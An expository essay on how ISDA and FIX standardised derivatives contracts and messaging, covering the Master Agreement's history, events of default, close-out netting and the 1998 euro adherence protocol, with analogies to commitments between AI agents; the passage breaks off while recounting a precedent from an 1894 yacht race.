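# Trade association rules for binding commitments in finance, and what they suggest for AI agents

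## Why competitors write common rules for their promises

Private ordering means that market participants write and administer their own rules, instead of receiving them from a legislature or regulator. Finance has two large examples. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association founded in 1985, publishes the standard contracts that banks, funds and companies use to deal in derivatives. The FIX Trading Community maintains the Financial Information eXchange (FIX) protocol, a common format for the electronic messages that carry orders and trades. Many members of these bodies agree on wording even though they compete with one another.

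Developers of AI agents now face a similar choice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, for a person or firm, called its principal. Agents from rival developers have begun to deal with one another, and some of those dealings involve promises. The kind of promise that members of ISDA and FIX trade helps explain how those associations came to matter.

### A swap as a promise lasting years

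A derivative is a contract whose value depends on an outside rate, price or event. Some derivatives trade on exchanges in standard form. Others are over-the-counter (OTC), meaning that two parties, called counterparties, negotiate the terms directly with each other. In a swap, one of the simplest OTC derivatives, the counterparties promise to exchange two streams of payments.

Awrey (2014), in *The Limits of Private Ordering Within Modern Financial Markets*, gives a stylised interest-rate swap with a notional amount of $100 million, a fixed rate of 6.5% and a floating rate two percentage points above the benchmark Libor (the London interbank rate). The parties use the notional amount only to calculate the payments and never exchange it. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at that floating rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees with a bank to pay 6.5% and receive the floating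 rate, once a year for five years. The bank's payments cover the interest the company owes its lender, so the company's uncertain interest cost becomes a fixed $6.5 million a year.

The party that owes more pays only the difference. If the benchmark is 4%, the bank owes $6 million and the company owes $6.5 million, so the company pays the bank $0.5 million. If the benchmark is 6%, the bank owes $8 million and pays the company $1.5 million.

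If the benchmark rises to 6% after the first payment and stays there, the company expects to receive $1.5 million in each of the four remaining years, or $6 million before discounting. If the bank then fails, the company loses that protection just when it needs it, and a replacement bank will want something near 8% for the same swap. If the benchmark had fallen to 3% instead, the company would owe the bank $1.5 million a year. When they sign, neither side knows which will end up as the creditor, so both have to worry about the other, whereas a borrower seldom has to worry about its lender. *Computable Contracts in the Financial Services Industry*, a 2022 survey, notes that such relationships may last many decades.

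This worry is also part of why dealers exist. A dealer is a bank or firm that stands ready to trade derivatives with many clients and with other dealers. Awrey traces the role to the capital controls of the Bretton Woods system, the monetary regime set up in 1944. A German firm that could not send money to its Chinese subsidiary could look for a Chinese firm that needed to fund a subsidiary in Germany. Each then lent to the other's subsidiary in local currency, so no money crossed a border. But if one firm became insolvent or walked away, the other's subsidiary had to find a new partner before its cash ran out. A bank with more clients and a more diverse balance sheet could stand between the two firms and bear that risk better.

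Modern dealers try to offset each promise with an opposite promise elsewhere, and in theory they earn the margin between the two instead of betting on rates. By June 2010, according to Awrey, the fourteen largest dealers were counterparties to swaps covering about 82% of the global notional amount. A small group of competitors therefore held a great many promises from one another.

### What common terms buy

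Before ISDA and similar bodies got involved, most parties drew up an ad hoc agreement for each trade. Even if each pair of firms drafted only one contract, fourteen dealers would need 91 contracts, and 800 firms (roughly ISDA's membership in 2014) would need 319,600. Most of those pairs never trade, so the real number is much lower, but it still grows far faster than the number of firms. A common text only has to be drafted once, although parties still negotiate details. What one firm's lawyers learn about a clause is also useful to everyone else who uses it.

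Common terms also make promises more credible. A written contract gives the other side more reason to expect performance only if both sides can predict what follows a breach, and this is easier with wording that hundreds of firms use than with wording that two firms have just written themselves. Dealers also benefit when they hedge. Suppose the bank in the example offsets its swap with a second bank, but the two contracts name different substitute rates for a day when the benchmark is not published. The bank may then owe more on one contract than it receives on the other, although it believed it had no exposure. Awrey counts lower hedging costs of this sort among the benefits of standard terms.

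A firm has reason to spend money on making its promises believable, because counterparties charge it more or stay away if they doubt it will keep them. Firms that build a shared market structure also expect to capture much of the gain when the market grows, so rivals may prefer to share the wording of their promises and compete on price.

Finally, common terms become more useful as more firms adopt them, which economists call a network effect. Awrey describes a loop in which lower costs attract more traders, more trades produce better price information, and better information lowers costs again. The growth of the OTC market fits this account, with its notional amount rising from $3.45 trillion in 1990 to about $710 trillion at the end of 2013. But this is weak evidence for the loop, because much else changed in finance over those years and notional amounts greatly overstate the money at risk.

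In *Assessing Transnational Private Regulation of the OTC Derivatives Market*, Rauterberg and Verstein (2013) observe that OTC swaps closely resemble one another, even though OTC contracts exist so that parties can customise them. ISDA had standardised even the terms that parties were free to vary. Rauterberg and Verstein call ISDA a private regulator and argue that the American and British governments knowingly relied on it. On that view, the OTC market before the 2008 crisis was regulated, contrary to the usual account, by rules that governments chose to let firms write.

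Once everyone uses a common text, a firm gains little by abandoning it on its own, even for something better. Awrey cites a study by Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati of government bonds issued between 1994 and 2003. Many of these bonds required every holder to consent before the issuer could change the payment terms, so a single holdout could block a rescue. Issuers moved to majority voting slowly and unevenly, even after Ecuador and Uruguay had used a workaround to restructure their debts. Some people defend the unanimity rule as a signal that the issuer does not expect to default, so its persistence may not be due only to inertia. Still, the case suggests that a standard can outlast the reasons for it, and that a core group of firms that both writes and interprets the rules can abuse the power this gives them.

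### Format, legal effect and conduct

A standard can set the format of a message, the legal effect of a promise, or the conduct promised. People often use the word "standard" without distinguishing among the three, but much of what we can learn from ISDA and FIX depends on the distinction.

A trade first needs a common message format. When the company and the bank confirm their swap by computer, both machines must read "6.5" as a percentage rate and not as a price. In *Standards Don't Come Naturally*, Saba and Klein (2022), who both hold office for FIX, compare it with the telephone and e-mail because users of each can reach one another without sharing a provider. A common format doesn't determine whether anyone owes anything as a result of a message. It doesn't guarantee shared understanding either, since two systems can accept the same field but interpret it differently. *LLM Agents Are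 the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) points out that technical standards often fall short of full agreement on meaning.

Legal effect covers whom the promise binds, what counts as a breach, how the parties may end the contract and who decides a dispute. These matters fall under the ISDA Master Agreement, which ISDA's *Legal Guidelines for Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2019) describe as the standard contract for all OTC derivatives between two parties. The split appears even within a single swap. *If we build it, will they come?* (2025) explains that the swap's payment formula reduces easily to if/then logic and to code, but the wider relationship also includes the events that may alter a payment obligation and the handling of disputes.

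Conduct is what the promisor has to do, which in the example is to pay 6.5% on $100 million each year. ISDA largely leaves this to the parties, who may pick any rate and any sum. Other private bodies do regulate conduct, such as sports leagues that forbid referees to bet on games, a comparison from Awrey. A rule among AI companies against building systems above some level of capability without agreed safeguards would also regulate conduct.

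Success with one of these does little for the others. Two firms can exchange flawless messages about a trade and then go to court over whether they had a contract, and an enforceable contract can oblige someone to do something foolish. Some standards are also hard to place in a single category. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presents a standard for how parties to an agent's transaction locate the terms, attach them to a payment and verify them afterwards. This bears on legal effect, because a court would have better evidence of what the parties agreed, but the standard doesn't supply the terms, so the parties would still have to find ones that both accept.

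### The same problem between AI agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents, unlike ordinary software, can plan and adapt to incomplete instructions. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the global system of identifiers for legal entities, reports that payment networks, technology providers and financial institutions are introducing infrastructure that lets agents negotiate access to data, start transactions and pay.

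Developers have made the most progress on format. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a set of rules for the format and exchange of data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) of April 2025 connects agents to one another. Other specifications build on A2A, adding data for checkout and rules for authorising payments, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP. The standards body Ecma International also has a message standard, which *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) describes as independent of the models and logic inside each agent.

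Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Chan and colleagues likewise treat communication between agents and the enforcement of their commitments as separate problems. For enforcement, they list escrow payments, legal contracts and smart contracts (agreements in code that a computer network executes). They also note that if a commitment exists only in an agent's trained weights, the user can escape it by shutting the agent down. Agents are not legal entities, so a promise has to bind the agent's principal if it is to outlast the agent.

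A problem with conduct remains, and it can arise even when everyone is willing to cooperate. For example, two delivery firms' agents might be negotiating over traffic data. The first firm's agent will share with any agent whose principal has promised not to resell the data. The second will share with any agent whose operator accepts a ban on passing data to others for payment. Each firm would gladly accept the other's restriction. But each agent checks for the condition in its own developer's wording, fails to find it, and refuses to share, even though the messages arrived intact and both agents read them correctly.

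Game theory has a simple version of this failure. A program equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies can sustain cooperation that would otherwise collapse, but renaming a single variable in one of them makes both refuse.

Agents built on language models need not be so literal. They can recognize that two clauses mean the same thing, or write a new one together. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that draft their own contracts, ranging from natural language to code. It cites economists who speculate that agents will cut transaction costs so far that tailor-made agreements become cheap. If they are right, saving drafting costs becomes a much weaker reason to use common terms.

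The argument from credibility holds up better. Two agents may agree that their clauses are equivalent, but their principals, and perhaps a judge, must later agree too, and a text written for one deal has no history of interpretation to guide them. Bargaining also risks revealing how much each side would concede. Someone who would give ten oranges for an apple has reason to pretend that five is the limit, and an agent that reveals its true limit can be exploited. Choosing from a short list of known clauses might require agents to reveal less, though this is a guess.

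Earlier attempts to standardise meaning suggest some caution. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, designed a language in which each message carried formal preconditions and intended effects, drawing on a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions. Agents on its most widely deployed platform did negotiate contracts, but *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) concludes that lighter designs built on ordinary web standards worked better than heavy, agent-specific ones. A common vocabulary for conditions would probably have to be much less demanding to use than FIPA's language.

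*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) expects the commercial practices of online trade to handle contract and liability problems better than broad demands for design guardrails, partly because much older institutions already dealt with trade between distant strangers. This supports letting private parties write the rules. But agents don't acquire such institutions just by meeting often. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) imagines agents negotiating over ad hoc channels across the internet, with no shared norms and no way to resolve disputes, and argues that no meaningful structure binds them.

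Bucknall and colleagues look for guidance in the history of internet protocols, where they find the same network effects and the same informal power held by whoever controls a popular specification. No published work seems to compare agent standards with ISDA or FIX at any length, so the lessons for agents here are inferences from the financial cases. The internet comparison fits best on questions of format. Derivatives dealers had to solve a different part of the problem, which was how to rely on a competitor's promises for years.

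## The ISDA Master Agreement

### Rival forms

The dealers ran into this problem in their paperwork. IBM and the World Bank made the first modern OTC derivative trade in 1981, a currency swap brokered by the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and other banks soon set up their own swap desks. ISDA (2025) describes the next few years in a fortieth-anniversary issue of its magazine, mostly through its founders' recollections. The founders have reason to think well of what they built, but their memories of the paperwork are unflattering and mostly agree.

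Traders usually agreed on a swap verbally. One side then sent a confirmation, and the lawyers started on the contract after that. Each dealer had its own template, so the lawyers had to reconcile two templates for every trade. The core of a swap was simple, but the templates differed on smaller matters, such as how to count the days in an interest period or which calendar of business days to follow. Signing sometimes took months, although the trade was already live. Some dealers called the back office the "Document Hotel", because drafts checked in and never checked out. Carolyn Jackson, who joined Chase Manhattan's swap team in 1983 and later ran ISDA, recalls that many swaps reached the end of their term before the documents were in place. If a counterparty had failed in the meantime, nobody could have been sure what the parties had agreed to do about it.

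People in the market called this the battle of the forms, and it often had little to do with substance. Jeffrey Golden, then a lawyer at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, remembers that lawyers fought for their own versions because those were familiar, not necessarily because they were right. Their firms told them not to change a word, in case a change stopped the form from working. Don Thompson, formerly a lawyer at JP Morgan, says that two banks would often exchange forms and then do nothing. The delivery firms' agents that reject an acceptable condition because its wording is unfamiliar have much the same problem.

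Tom Jasper of Salomon Brothers knew the heads of swaps at most of the other American dealers, and he called them together. In March 1984, ten firms met for a day at a hotel in Palm Beach, Florida. Nine were American, including Salomon, Goldman Sachs and Citicorp, and the tenth was the British bank Kleinwort Benson. They agreed to try to write one standard contract. When they met again in July and October, they brought lawyers. Each law firm had already written a swap agreement for its own client and wanted the standard to be based on it. An attempt to merge the in-house contracts produced a draft that looked too much like one firm's form, and the reaction nearly ended the project.

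The group then appointed Cravath as drafting counsel, and Golden and his colleague Dan Cunningham proposed something smaller, a list of terms that any swap contract could refer to. They compiled it from the components that existing agreements had in common, and made it look so different from a contract that no dealer could tell whether it was based on the dealer's own form. They named it the Code of SWAPS, where SWAPS stands for "standard wording, assumptions and provisions for swaps". It ran to 26 pages and covered only interest-rate swaps in US dollars.

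The code was a set of definitions, and a dealer could use as many of them as it liked in its own contract. Nobody had to concede that a competitor's form was better, which is probably why the dealers could agree on the code when they could not agree on a contract. They incorporated ISDA in New York on 23 May 1985, in part to own the copyright, because they did not want any single dealer to control the market's vocabulary. ISDA says the backlog began to shrink within weeks but gives no figures.

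### From the code to a master agreement

A revised code in 1986 added a list of possible events of default, standard statements for each party to make about itself, and tax provisions for cross-border trades. Meanwhile, a group in London had begun to draft a complete contract. London dealers traded currency swaps as well as dollar interest-rate swaps, so they needed a broader text. The two groups hardly communicated at first, and their drafts differed widely when they met in London in late 1986. They compared the drafts clause by clause and made them as consistent as they could.

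In 1987 ISDA published two agreements. The Interest Rate Swap Agreement served the New York market under New York law. The Interest Rate and Currency Exchange Agreement served London and let the parties choose English or New York law. Michael Canby, who drafted ISDA's early documents under English law, says the market settled fairly quickly on the second agreement.

Neither agreement covered every kind of derivative, and some bank staff resisted extending them. Patrick de Saint-Aignan, who chaired ISDA from 1987 to 1988, recalls that the foreign-exchange department saw things very differently and that equity traders did not want their fixed-income colleagues involved in equity swaps. An English member of ISDA's board warned that the association's members might one day be managing the price risk of used cars, but the board decided to expand anyway.

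The 1992 Master Agreement could govern any type of derivative, which mattered most when a counterparty failed. A bank that had gained on an equity option and lost on an interest-rate swap with the same counterparty could now set one against the other, because both trades fell under one contract. *ISDA master agreement as a source of lex mercatoria* (Klementiev, 2025) explains that ISDA issued the agreement in two versions, one for parties in the same jurisdiction and one for cross-border trading.

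ISDA revised the agreement again after the financial crisis of 1998 and published the new version in 2002. More than 100 members commented on drafts, according to GlobalCapital's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Made Simple*. ISDA kept the agreement's structure but rewrote every substantive provision, and the text grew from 18 pages to 27. The added length is somewhat at odds with Golden's view that length and detail can kill a standard form.

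The new version spread slowly. GlobalCapital's *ISDA's Ugly Duckling* describes early use as "slight and sporadic", even though ISDA had obtained 41 legal opinions on it. ISDA also published a form of amendment that let firms keep their 1992 agreements and replace only the method of valuing terminated trades. This may have slowed the switch, because firms could get the main improvement without giving up a contract they knew.

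Both versions are still in use. ISDA's training slides (2025) list the 1992 cross-border version alongside the 2002 one and describe the 1992 single-jurisdiction version as rarely used. On 5 June 2026, Royal Bank of Canada and PMF 2026-1 PLC signed ISDA's *2002 Master Agreement* (2002). Rauterberg and Verstein cite an estimate that more than 90% of OTC derivative trades use an ISDA master agreement.

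### How the documents fit together

Two parties sign the master agreement once. They record their choices and changes in a separate document called the schedule, leaving the printed text unedited. They then document each trade in a short confirmation.

In the swap between the company and the bank, the confirmation would state the $100 million notional amount, the 6.5% fixed rate, the floating rate (two percentage points above the benchmark), the payment dates and the five-year term. It would not explain how to count days or what to do if the benchmark is not published. A confirmation can refer to a booklet of definitions for these rules, which ISDA publishes for that type of product. The booklets cover interest rates, currencies, shares, commodities, credit and inflation, among other products. Golden compares the master agreement to a razor without blades, and the booklets to the blades that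 parties use to tailor each trade.

This modular design also made agreement easier to reach. Separate groups of specialists could write the booklets at their own pace, so the equity traders didn't have to wait for the currency traders or accept their conventions. ISDA could also update a definition without revising the master agreement.

A credit support annex deals with collateral, meaning cash or securities that one party hands over as protection against its own default. If the benchmark rises to 6% after the first year of the swap, the floating rate becomes 8% and the company expects $1.5 million in each of the next four years. Discounted at 6%, those payments are worth about $5.2 million. If the parties have agreed to full collateral, the bank hands over roughly that much, and the company can keep it if the bank fails. ISDA published versions of the annex for New York, English and Japanese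 law in 1994 and 1995. Under the New York version, the party receiving collateral gets a security interest in it, while under the English transfer version the recipient becomes the owner.

When the documents conflict, section 1(b) of the 2002 text provides that the schedule prevails over the rest of the master agreement, and a confirmation prevails over both for the trade it records. For example, the printed text gives a party one business day after notice to make good a missed payment. The company and the bank could extend this to three days in the schedule, then agree on two days in the confirmation of one large swap. Two days would apply to payments on that swap and three to payments on all their other trades. Because the more specific document prevails, the parties can depart from the standard text without rewriting it.

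### One contract, and a condition on every payment

Section 1(c) joins the master agreement and all the confirmations into a single contract. The parties declare that they rely on this and would not otherwise enter into any trade. The clause becomes important when a party goes bankrupt.

In many legal systems, the person who administers a bankrupt firm may keep contracts that benefit the firm and reject the others, a practice called cherry-picking. Suppose a solvent company has twenty separate swaps with a bankrupt bank. The administrator could demand full payment on the swaps where the company owes money and reject the rest, leaving the company to claim what it is owed alongside the bank's other creditors. If the twenty swaps form one contract, the administrator should have to take all of them or none. A bankruptcy court may not accept this on the contract's wording alone, so ISDA has also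 campaigned for statutes that protect this all-or-none treatment.

Section 2 requires each party to make the payments specified in the confirmations, but under section 2(a)(iii) a party owes a payment only if no event of default or potential event of default is continuing with respect to the other party. A potential event of default is an event that will become an event of default once someone gives notice or enough time passes. In its slides, ISDA calls this conditionality and counts it among the agreement's pillars, along with the single agreement and close-out netting.

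Suppose the floating rate is 6%, half a point below the fixed rate, so the company owes the bank $0.5 million next week. If the bank enters bankruptcy today, the company may hold the money back without getting a court order or ending the swap. Without this condition, the company might have to pay a firm that will probably never pay it anything in return.

But the condition also gives the solvent party an advantage that has little to do with safety. If it is losing on its trades, it can stop paying for as long as the default continues, without terminating the trades. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, courts had to consider whether it can do so indefinitely.

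Under section 2(c), a more routine clause, the company and the bank pay only the difference between what they owe each other on the same day, in the same currency and under the same trade. They can choose in the schedule to extend this across several trades. This payment netting happens throughout the life of the contract, while close-out netting happens only when the trades end early.

### What counts as a default

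The 2002 agreement has eight standard events of default. Four concern the contract and the documents that support it:

- A party fails to make a payment or delivery and does not put this right within one business day after notice.
- A party breaches another obligation and does not put it right within 30 days after notice, or it rejects the contract altogether.
- A party's collateral arrangement or guarantee fails.
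- A party's statement about itself, such as that it has the power to sign, proves materially wrong or misleading.

Even the simplest of these takes some care to apply. In an example from ISDA's 2019 guidelines, a bank misses a payment on Monday and receives notice on Tuesday. Wednesday is a public holiday where the bank is based, so the day of grace is Thursday. If the money still has not arrived, the event of default occurs on Friday.

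The remaining four events let a party act on trouble elsewhere, before its counterparty misses a payment to it. They are default on certain other trades between the same parties, default on borrowed money, bankruptcy, and a merger in which the new entity does not take over the contract. The clause on borrowed money, called cross-default, applies only if the parties select it in the schedule, and they normally set a threshold so that a small unpaid debt does not trigger it. In ISDA's example, the threshold is $10 million and a bank defaults on two loans from different lenders, for $6 million and $5 million. Together the loans exceed the threshold, so the bank's swap counterparty may end its trades with the bank even though the bank has paid everything it owes on them.

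The bankruptcy clause has to work in many countries, so ISDA drafted it broadly enough to cover similar proceedings under any insolvency law. If a party's own regulator starts the proceedings, default is immediate. If an ordinary creditor files a petition, the 2002 version gives the party 15 days to have it dismissed or halted, down from 30 in the 1992 version. Rauterberg and Verstein report practitioners' complaint that a slow court clerk may take more than 15 days just to issue a summons, so an unfounded petition could put a healthy firm in default. They reply that a shorter period makes the result depend less on each country's bureaucracy. Both points seem right, and the 2002 version puts certainty for the creditor ahead of giving the firm more time to deal with the petition.

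The events generally apply to both parties in the same way, which suits a contract where either party could end up as the creditor.

The agreement deals separately with events for which neither side is to blame, called termination events. A new law might make a payment illegal, a disaster might make it impossible, or a tax change might make it more expensive. The parties can then often end only the affected trades. They can also choose to count a merger as a termination event if it leaves one side much weaker, for example by lowering a bank's credit rating from AAA to BBB. They can add other events too, commonly a downgrade of a party's credit rating or a sharp fall in the value of a fund.

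### Ending the trades and working out one sum

An event of default usually gives the other party a choice and does not end anything by itself. If that party decides to terminate, section 6 of the 2002 text, which ISDA titles "Early Termination; Close-Out Netting", sets out the procedure:

1. The non-defaulting party sends a notice that identifies the default and names a termination date no more than 20 days ahead. On that date all the trades end, even if the other side has put the default right by then.
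2. The regular payments on those trades stop. The parties now owe only what the close-out calculation produces.
3. The non-defaulting party values each trade, or each group of trades, by working out what it would cost to replace. A trade in its favour has a positive value and a trade against it has a negative one.
4. It adds up these values, adds any overdue sums that the defaulting party owes it, and subtracts any overdue sums that it owes the defaulting party. It then sends a statement showing its calculations.

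The defaulting party pays the total if it is positive, and the non-defaulting party pays if it is negative. Default therefore doesn't cancel the defaulting party's gains.

The one exception to the need for notice is automatic early termination. If the parties choose it in the schedule, certain bankruptcy events end all the trades without anyone acting. If the event is the filing of a petition, the trades end just before the filing, presumably so that the termination is complete before insolvency law can interfere. But the solvent party loses the choice of when to terminate, and may not know at first that its trades have ended.

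That choice can be useful to a party whose trades are losing money, because terminating would require it to make a large payment to the defaulting party. Keeping trades in place can also benefit the market as a whole. Akihiro Wani, who was ISDA's legal counsel in Japan, recalls that when the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan collapsed in 1998, ISDA made sure counterparties understood they could waive termination. None of the bank's derivatives ended early, and the payments continued.

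Valuation is the most contentious part of the procedure. The early drafters wanted a figure that courts would not reopen, so they had the parties get a price from other dealers instead of a judge. The 1992 agreement offered two methods. Under Market Quotation, a party asked leading dealers what they would charge to step into the trade. Under Loss, it made its own estimate, which the news report *Isda publishes new master agreement* describes as simply guessing. Market Quotation gave clearer instructions but required dealers to be willing to quote, and they may not be in a crisis, when many firms need prices at once.

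The 2002 agreement has a single valuation method, called Close-out Amount. The party doing the valuation must act in good faith and use commercially reasonable procedures to reach a commercially reasonable result. It can use quotations, market data such as interest rates and, in some circumstances, its own models. But it must consider outside information unless it reasonably believes that none is available or that using it would give an unreasonable result.

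This method is more flexible than Market Quotation and gives more guidance than Loss, but it lets a party with a stake in the result calculate it. "Commercially reasonable" is also easier to dispute than a formula. ISDA seems to have accepted these drawbacks because a precise procedure is useless when nobody can carry it out. Where a termination event affects both parties, each calculates its own figure and the final amount is the average of the two.

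### What netting is worth

Suppose a solvent firm has three trades with a counterparty that has just gone bankrupt. Two are worth $10 million and $3 million to the firm. The third is worth $8 million to the counterparty, so the firm counts it as minus $8 million. There is no collateral, and the counterparty's estate (the assets left for its creditors) will pay 40% of each claim.

| Millions of dollars | Without netting | With netting |
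|---|---:|---:|
| The firm pays the estate | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| The firm claims from the estate | 13.0 | 5.0 |
| The firm recovers 40% of its claim | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| The firm's loss | 7.8 | 3.0 |

Without netting, the firm must pay the $8 million in full. Its $13 million of gains become an ordinary claim, on which it recovers $5.2 million and loses $7.8 million. With netting, the three values combine into a single claim of $5 million, on which the firm recovers $2 million and loses $3 million.

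Netting thus saves the firm $4.8 million, or 60% of the $8 million it owed, because the firm in effect uses its own debt to collect in full on part of what the counterparty owed it. In general, if *G* is the total value of the trades in the firm's favour, *L* the total of those against it, and *r* the share that the estate pays, netting saves the firm (1 − *r*) times the smaller of *G* and *L*. The benefit is therefore largest between parties that trade heavily in both directions, as dealers do, while a client with a single swap gains nothing.

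The firm's saving comes at the expense of the bankrupt counterparty's other creditors, such as people who lent it money or supplied it with goods. Without netting, the estate takes in $8 million and pays out $5.2 million, so it ends up $2.8 million ahead. With netting, it pays out $2 million. If the 40% rate stays the same, the estate has $4.8 million less for those creditors, which is the amount the firm saved.

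The main argument for netting is that, before any bankruptcy, it lets dealers safely do more business with the same capital. A dealer with netting knows that it has $5 million at risk with this counterparty, while a dealer without it has to prepare for a $13 million claim. This has been especially true since bank regulators began to recognise netting in their capital rules. Mark Brickell, who chaired ISDA from 1988 to 1992, says that dealers could not have found the capital for their business without netting. He may well be right, but his point is about the size of the derivatives market and does not address the complaint of a bankrupt bank's other creditors.

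### Golden's remark about behaviour

Looking back, Golden told ISDA that it "never sought to standardise behaviour". He contrasted ISDA's documents with exchanges, where everyone trades the same contract. He thought the documents were valuable because they let each party trade in the way that suited it.

This is accurate as a description of the trades themselves, since the parties set their own terms and can invent new products. ISDA standardised the vocabulary and the legal effect of the promise. Rick Grove, who became ISDA's chief executive in 1997, describes its standard language as a library of terms from which parties can assemble trades in an infinite number of ways. He says common wording helped the market for custom trades to grow, because the parties could focus on what was unusual about a trade instead of arguing about how to count days.

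The remark is less convincing once something goes wrong, because the agreement then sets rules for how people must behave. It determines how long a party has to correct a missed payment, who may end the trades, who values them and what the valuer must consider. Golden himself recalls that the dealers wanted to seal the market off so that they would not have to rely on judges, and that they designed the damages clause to stop courts from second-guessing the market's valuation. ISDA has also worked on conduct outside the contract. Rauterberg and Verstein note that it joined the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and officials, in drawing up best practices for the swap business. It might be more accurate to say that ISDA standardised the consequences of breaking a promise while leaving firms free to choose what they promised.

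Some scholars doubt that firms are so free even at the start. Klementiev cites M. Borowicz's view that the master agreement is a "regulatory contract", which limits how far its users can depart from its terms. The legal limits are loose because the schedule overrides the printed text, but the practical pressures are stronger. A dealer that changes a clause for one client may find that its hedge with another bank no longer matches. It may also lose the benefit of legal opinions on the standard wording.

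Even so, the parties have a good deal to settle in the schedule. The company and the bank would have to decide, among other things:

- whether cross-default applies, and above what sum
- which affiliates' defaults count as defaults by the party itself
- whether anyone guarantees either side's obligations
- whether bankruptcy ends the trades automatically
- which extra termination events to add
- whether to net payments across different trades.

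Several of these are choices from a standard list, and a lawyer who has negotiated one schedule will recognise most of the next. The choices still matter, because a low cross-default threshold or a rating trigger can determine whether a troubled firm keeps its hedges or loses them all at once.

Most schedules are private, so it is hard to tell how much firms negotiate overall, but the 2002 revision offers an indirect clue. Chin, Collins and colleagues note in *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement* that ISDA included various changes to the 1992 form that had already become market practice. GlobalCapital gives the example of a clause on set-off, which lets a party deduct debts under other contracts from the final sum. Firms had evidently been adding similar wording contract by contract until ISDA made it standard. Negotiation in the schedule thus seems to have served partly as a trial for the next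 version of the master text.

Repos, which are short-term loans in the form of a sale and repurchase of securities, have their own master agreement from another association, and so does securities lending. ISDA has raised the idea of a single agreement for derivatives, repos and securities lending. This could bring efficiencies, but *Isda's 'master' master agreement courts controversy* reports that many in the market remain sceptical.

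## Changing thousands of contracts at once by adherence protocol

A firm can't amend its master agreements on its own, because Section 9(b) requires every amendment to be in writing and both parties to sign it or confirm it electronically. A dealer that wants to change one clause in its contracts with 1,000 counterparties therefore needs 1,000 consents. Under ISDA's adherence protocol, a firm instead signs one letter, which amends its contracts with every other firm that has signed. ISDA first used such a protocol in 1998, to prepare for the euro.

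### Eleven currencies about to disappear

On 1 January 1999 the euro replaced the currencies of eleven countries, including the German mark, the French franc and the Italian lira. ISDA recalls that tens of thousands of trades referred to those currencies. Many also relied on interest rates that were about to be discontinued. A swap in francs might use Pibor, the Paris interbank rate, which was due to be replaced by Euribor, a single rate for the euro zone.

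Lawyers at Allen & Overy, ISDA's outside counsel, worried that a firm losing money on a swap of marks for francs might try to escape it by citing *Krell v Henry*, an English case from 1903. Henry had agreed to rent Krell's flat on Pall Mall in London to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII. The king fell ill, the procession did not go ahead as planned, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50. The court sided with him because the contract had lost its purpose, which lawyers call frustration.

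This danger was smaller than it sounds, because the EU and New York had already adopted laws to keep such contracts in force. ISDA's *Original EMU Protocol (1998)* describes its own clause on this as confirming those laws and clarifying the position elsewhere. (EMU is the EU's economic and monetary union.) But practical problems remained. Once marks and francs were both units of the euro, the payment-netting clause in section 2(c) would probably have required firms to net payments in one against payments in the other, and most people in the market expected back offices would not be ready.

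Jeffrey Golden, who by then led the Allen & Overy team, says the changes had to take effect at midnight on 31 December. Earlier changes would have disturbed contracts still running in the old currencies, and later ones would have left a gap. Firms could not realistically have renegotiated every contract individually on that timetable.

### From letter to amendment

The procedure in 1998 had four steps:

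1. ISDA published a fixed text with five amendments. They confirmed that contracts continued, named successors to the disappearing rates, switched off netting between the old currencies, updated some definitions and allowed adjustments to options on bonds.
2. Between 6 May and 30 September, a firm sent ISDA a signed letter stating which of the five amendments it accepted.
3. ISDA posted a copy of the letter on its website, with a typed name in place of the signature for security.
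4. Firms checked the website for their counterparties' letters. Wherever two letters chose the same amendment, it became part of every existing master agreement between those two firms.

If the bank in the earlier swap accepted all five amendments and the company accepted only the first two, only those two would change their contract. If the company did not sign, the bank's letter would have no effect on the contract. ISDA's *Counterparty Letter* likewise says that the process is multilateral but has the same effect as a separate amendment between two firms.

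Any attempt to alter the wording was invalid. A firm could announce that its letter would not apply to counterparties that signed after a certain date, but it could not undo a match it had already made. Each legal entity needed its own letter and paid $500. The September deadline left firms three months to adjust their computer systems and negotiate with any counterparty that had not signed or had matched only in part.

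Everyone chose from the same list, so checking for a match was trivial. If the two delivery firms in the earlier example had ticked the same clause on a common list, their agents would have had no wording to compare, though somebody would still have had to write the list.

### The International Court of Justice and a yacht race

Golden took the idea of matching from the International Court of Justice, which he had studied about thirty years earlier. The court hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A state can accept it for all cases or make exceptions, such as for national security. Acceptance is reciprocal, so one state can bring another before the court only in disputes that both have agreed to let it hear. If one state excludes national security and the other excludes nothing, neither can force the other to litigate a national security dispute. Golden saw that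 firms could amend their contracts in the same way, without all making the same choices.

The lawyers also had to show that this procedure would produce an enforceable contract. English law usually looks for an offer from one party and an acceptance by the other. Here, each firm sent its letter to ISDA rather than to the other firm. The letters might be sent months apart, and neither firm necessarily knew whether the other would sign, so it was hard to say which letter was the offer.

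John Berry, a member of Golden's team, found a precedent in a yacht race on the Firth of Clyde in July 1894. Each owner had agreed to racing rules that required owners to pay for any damage their yachts caused by breaking the rules. The *Satanita* broke a rule, hit Lord Dunraven's *Valkyrie II* and sank it. The two owners had no direct agreement with each other, but Dunraven won in the Court of Appeal.

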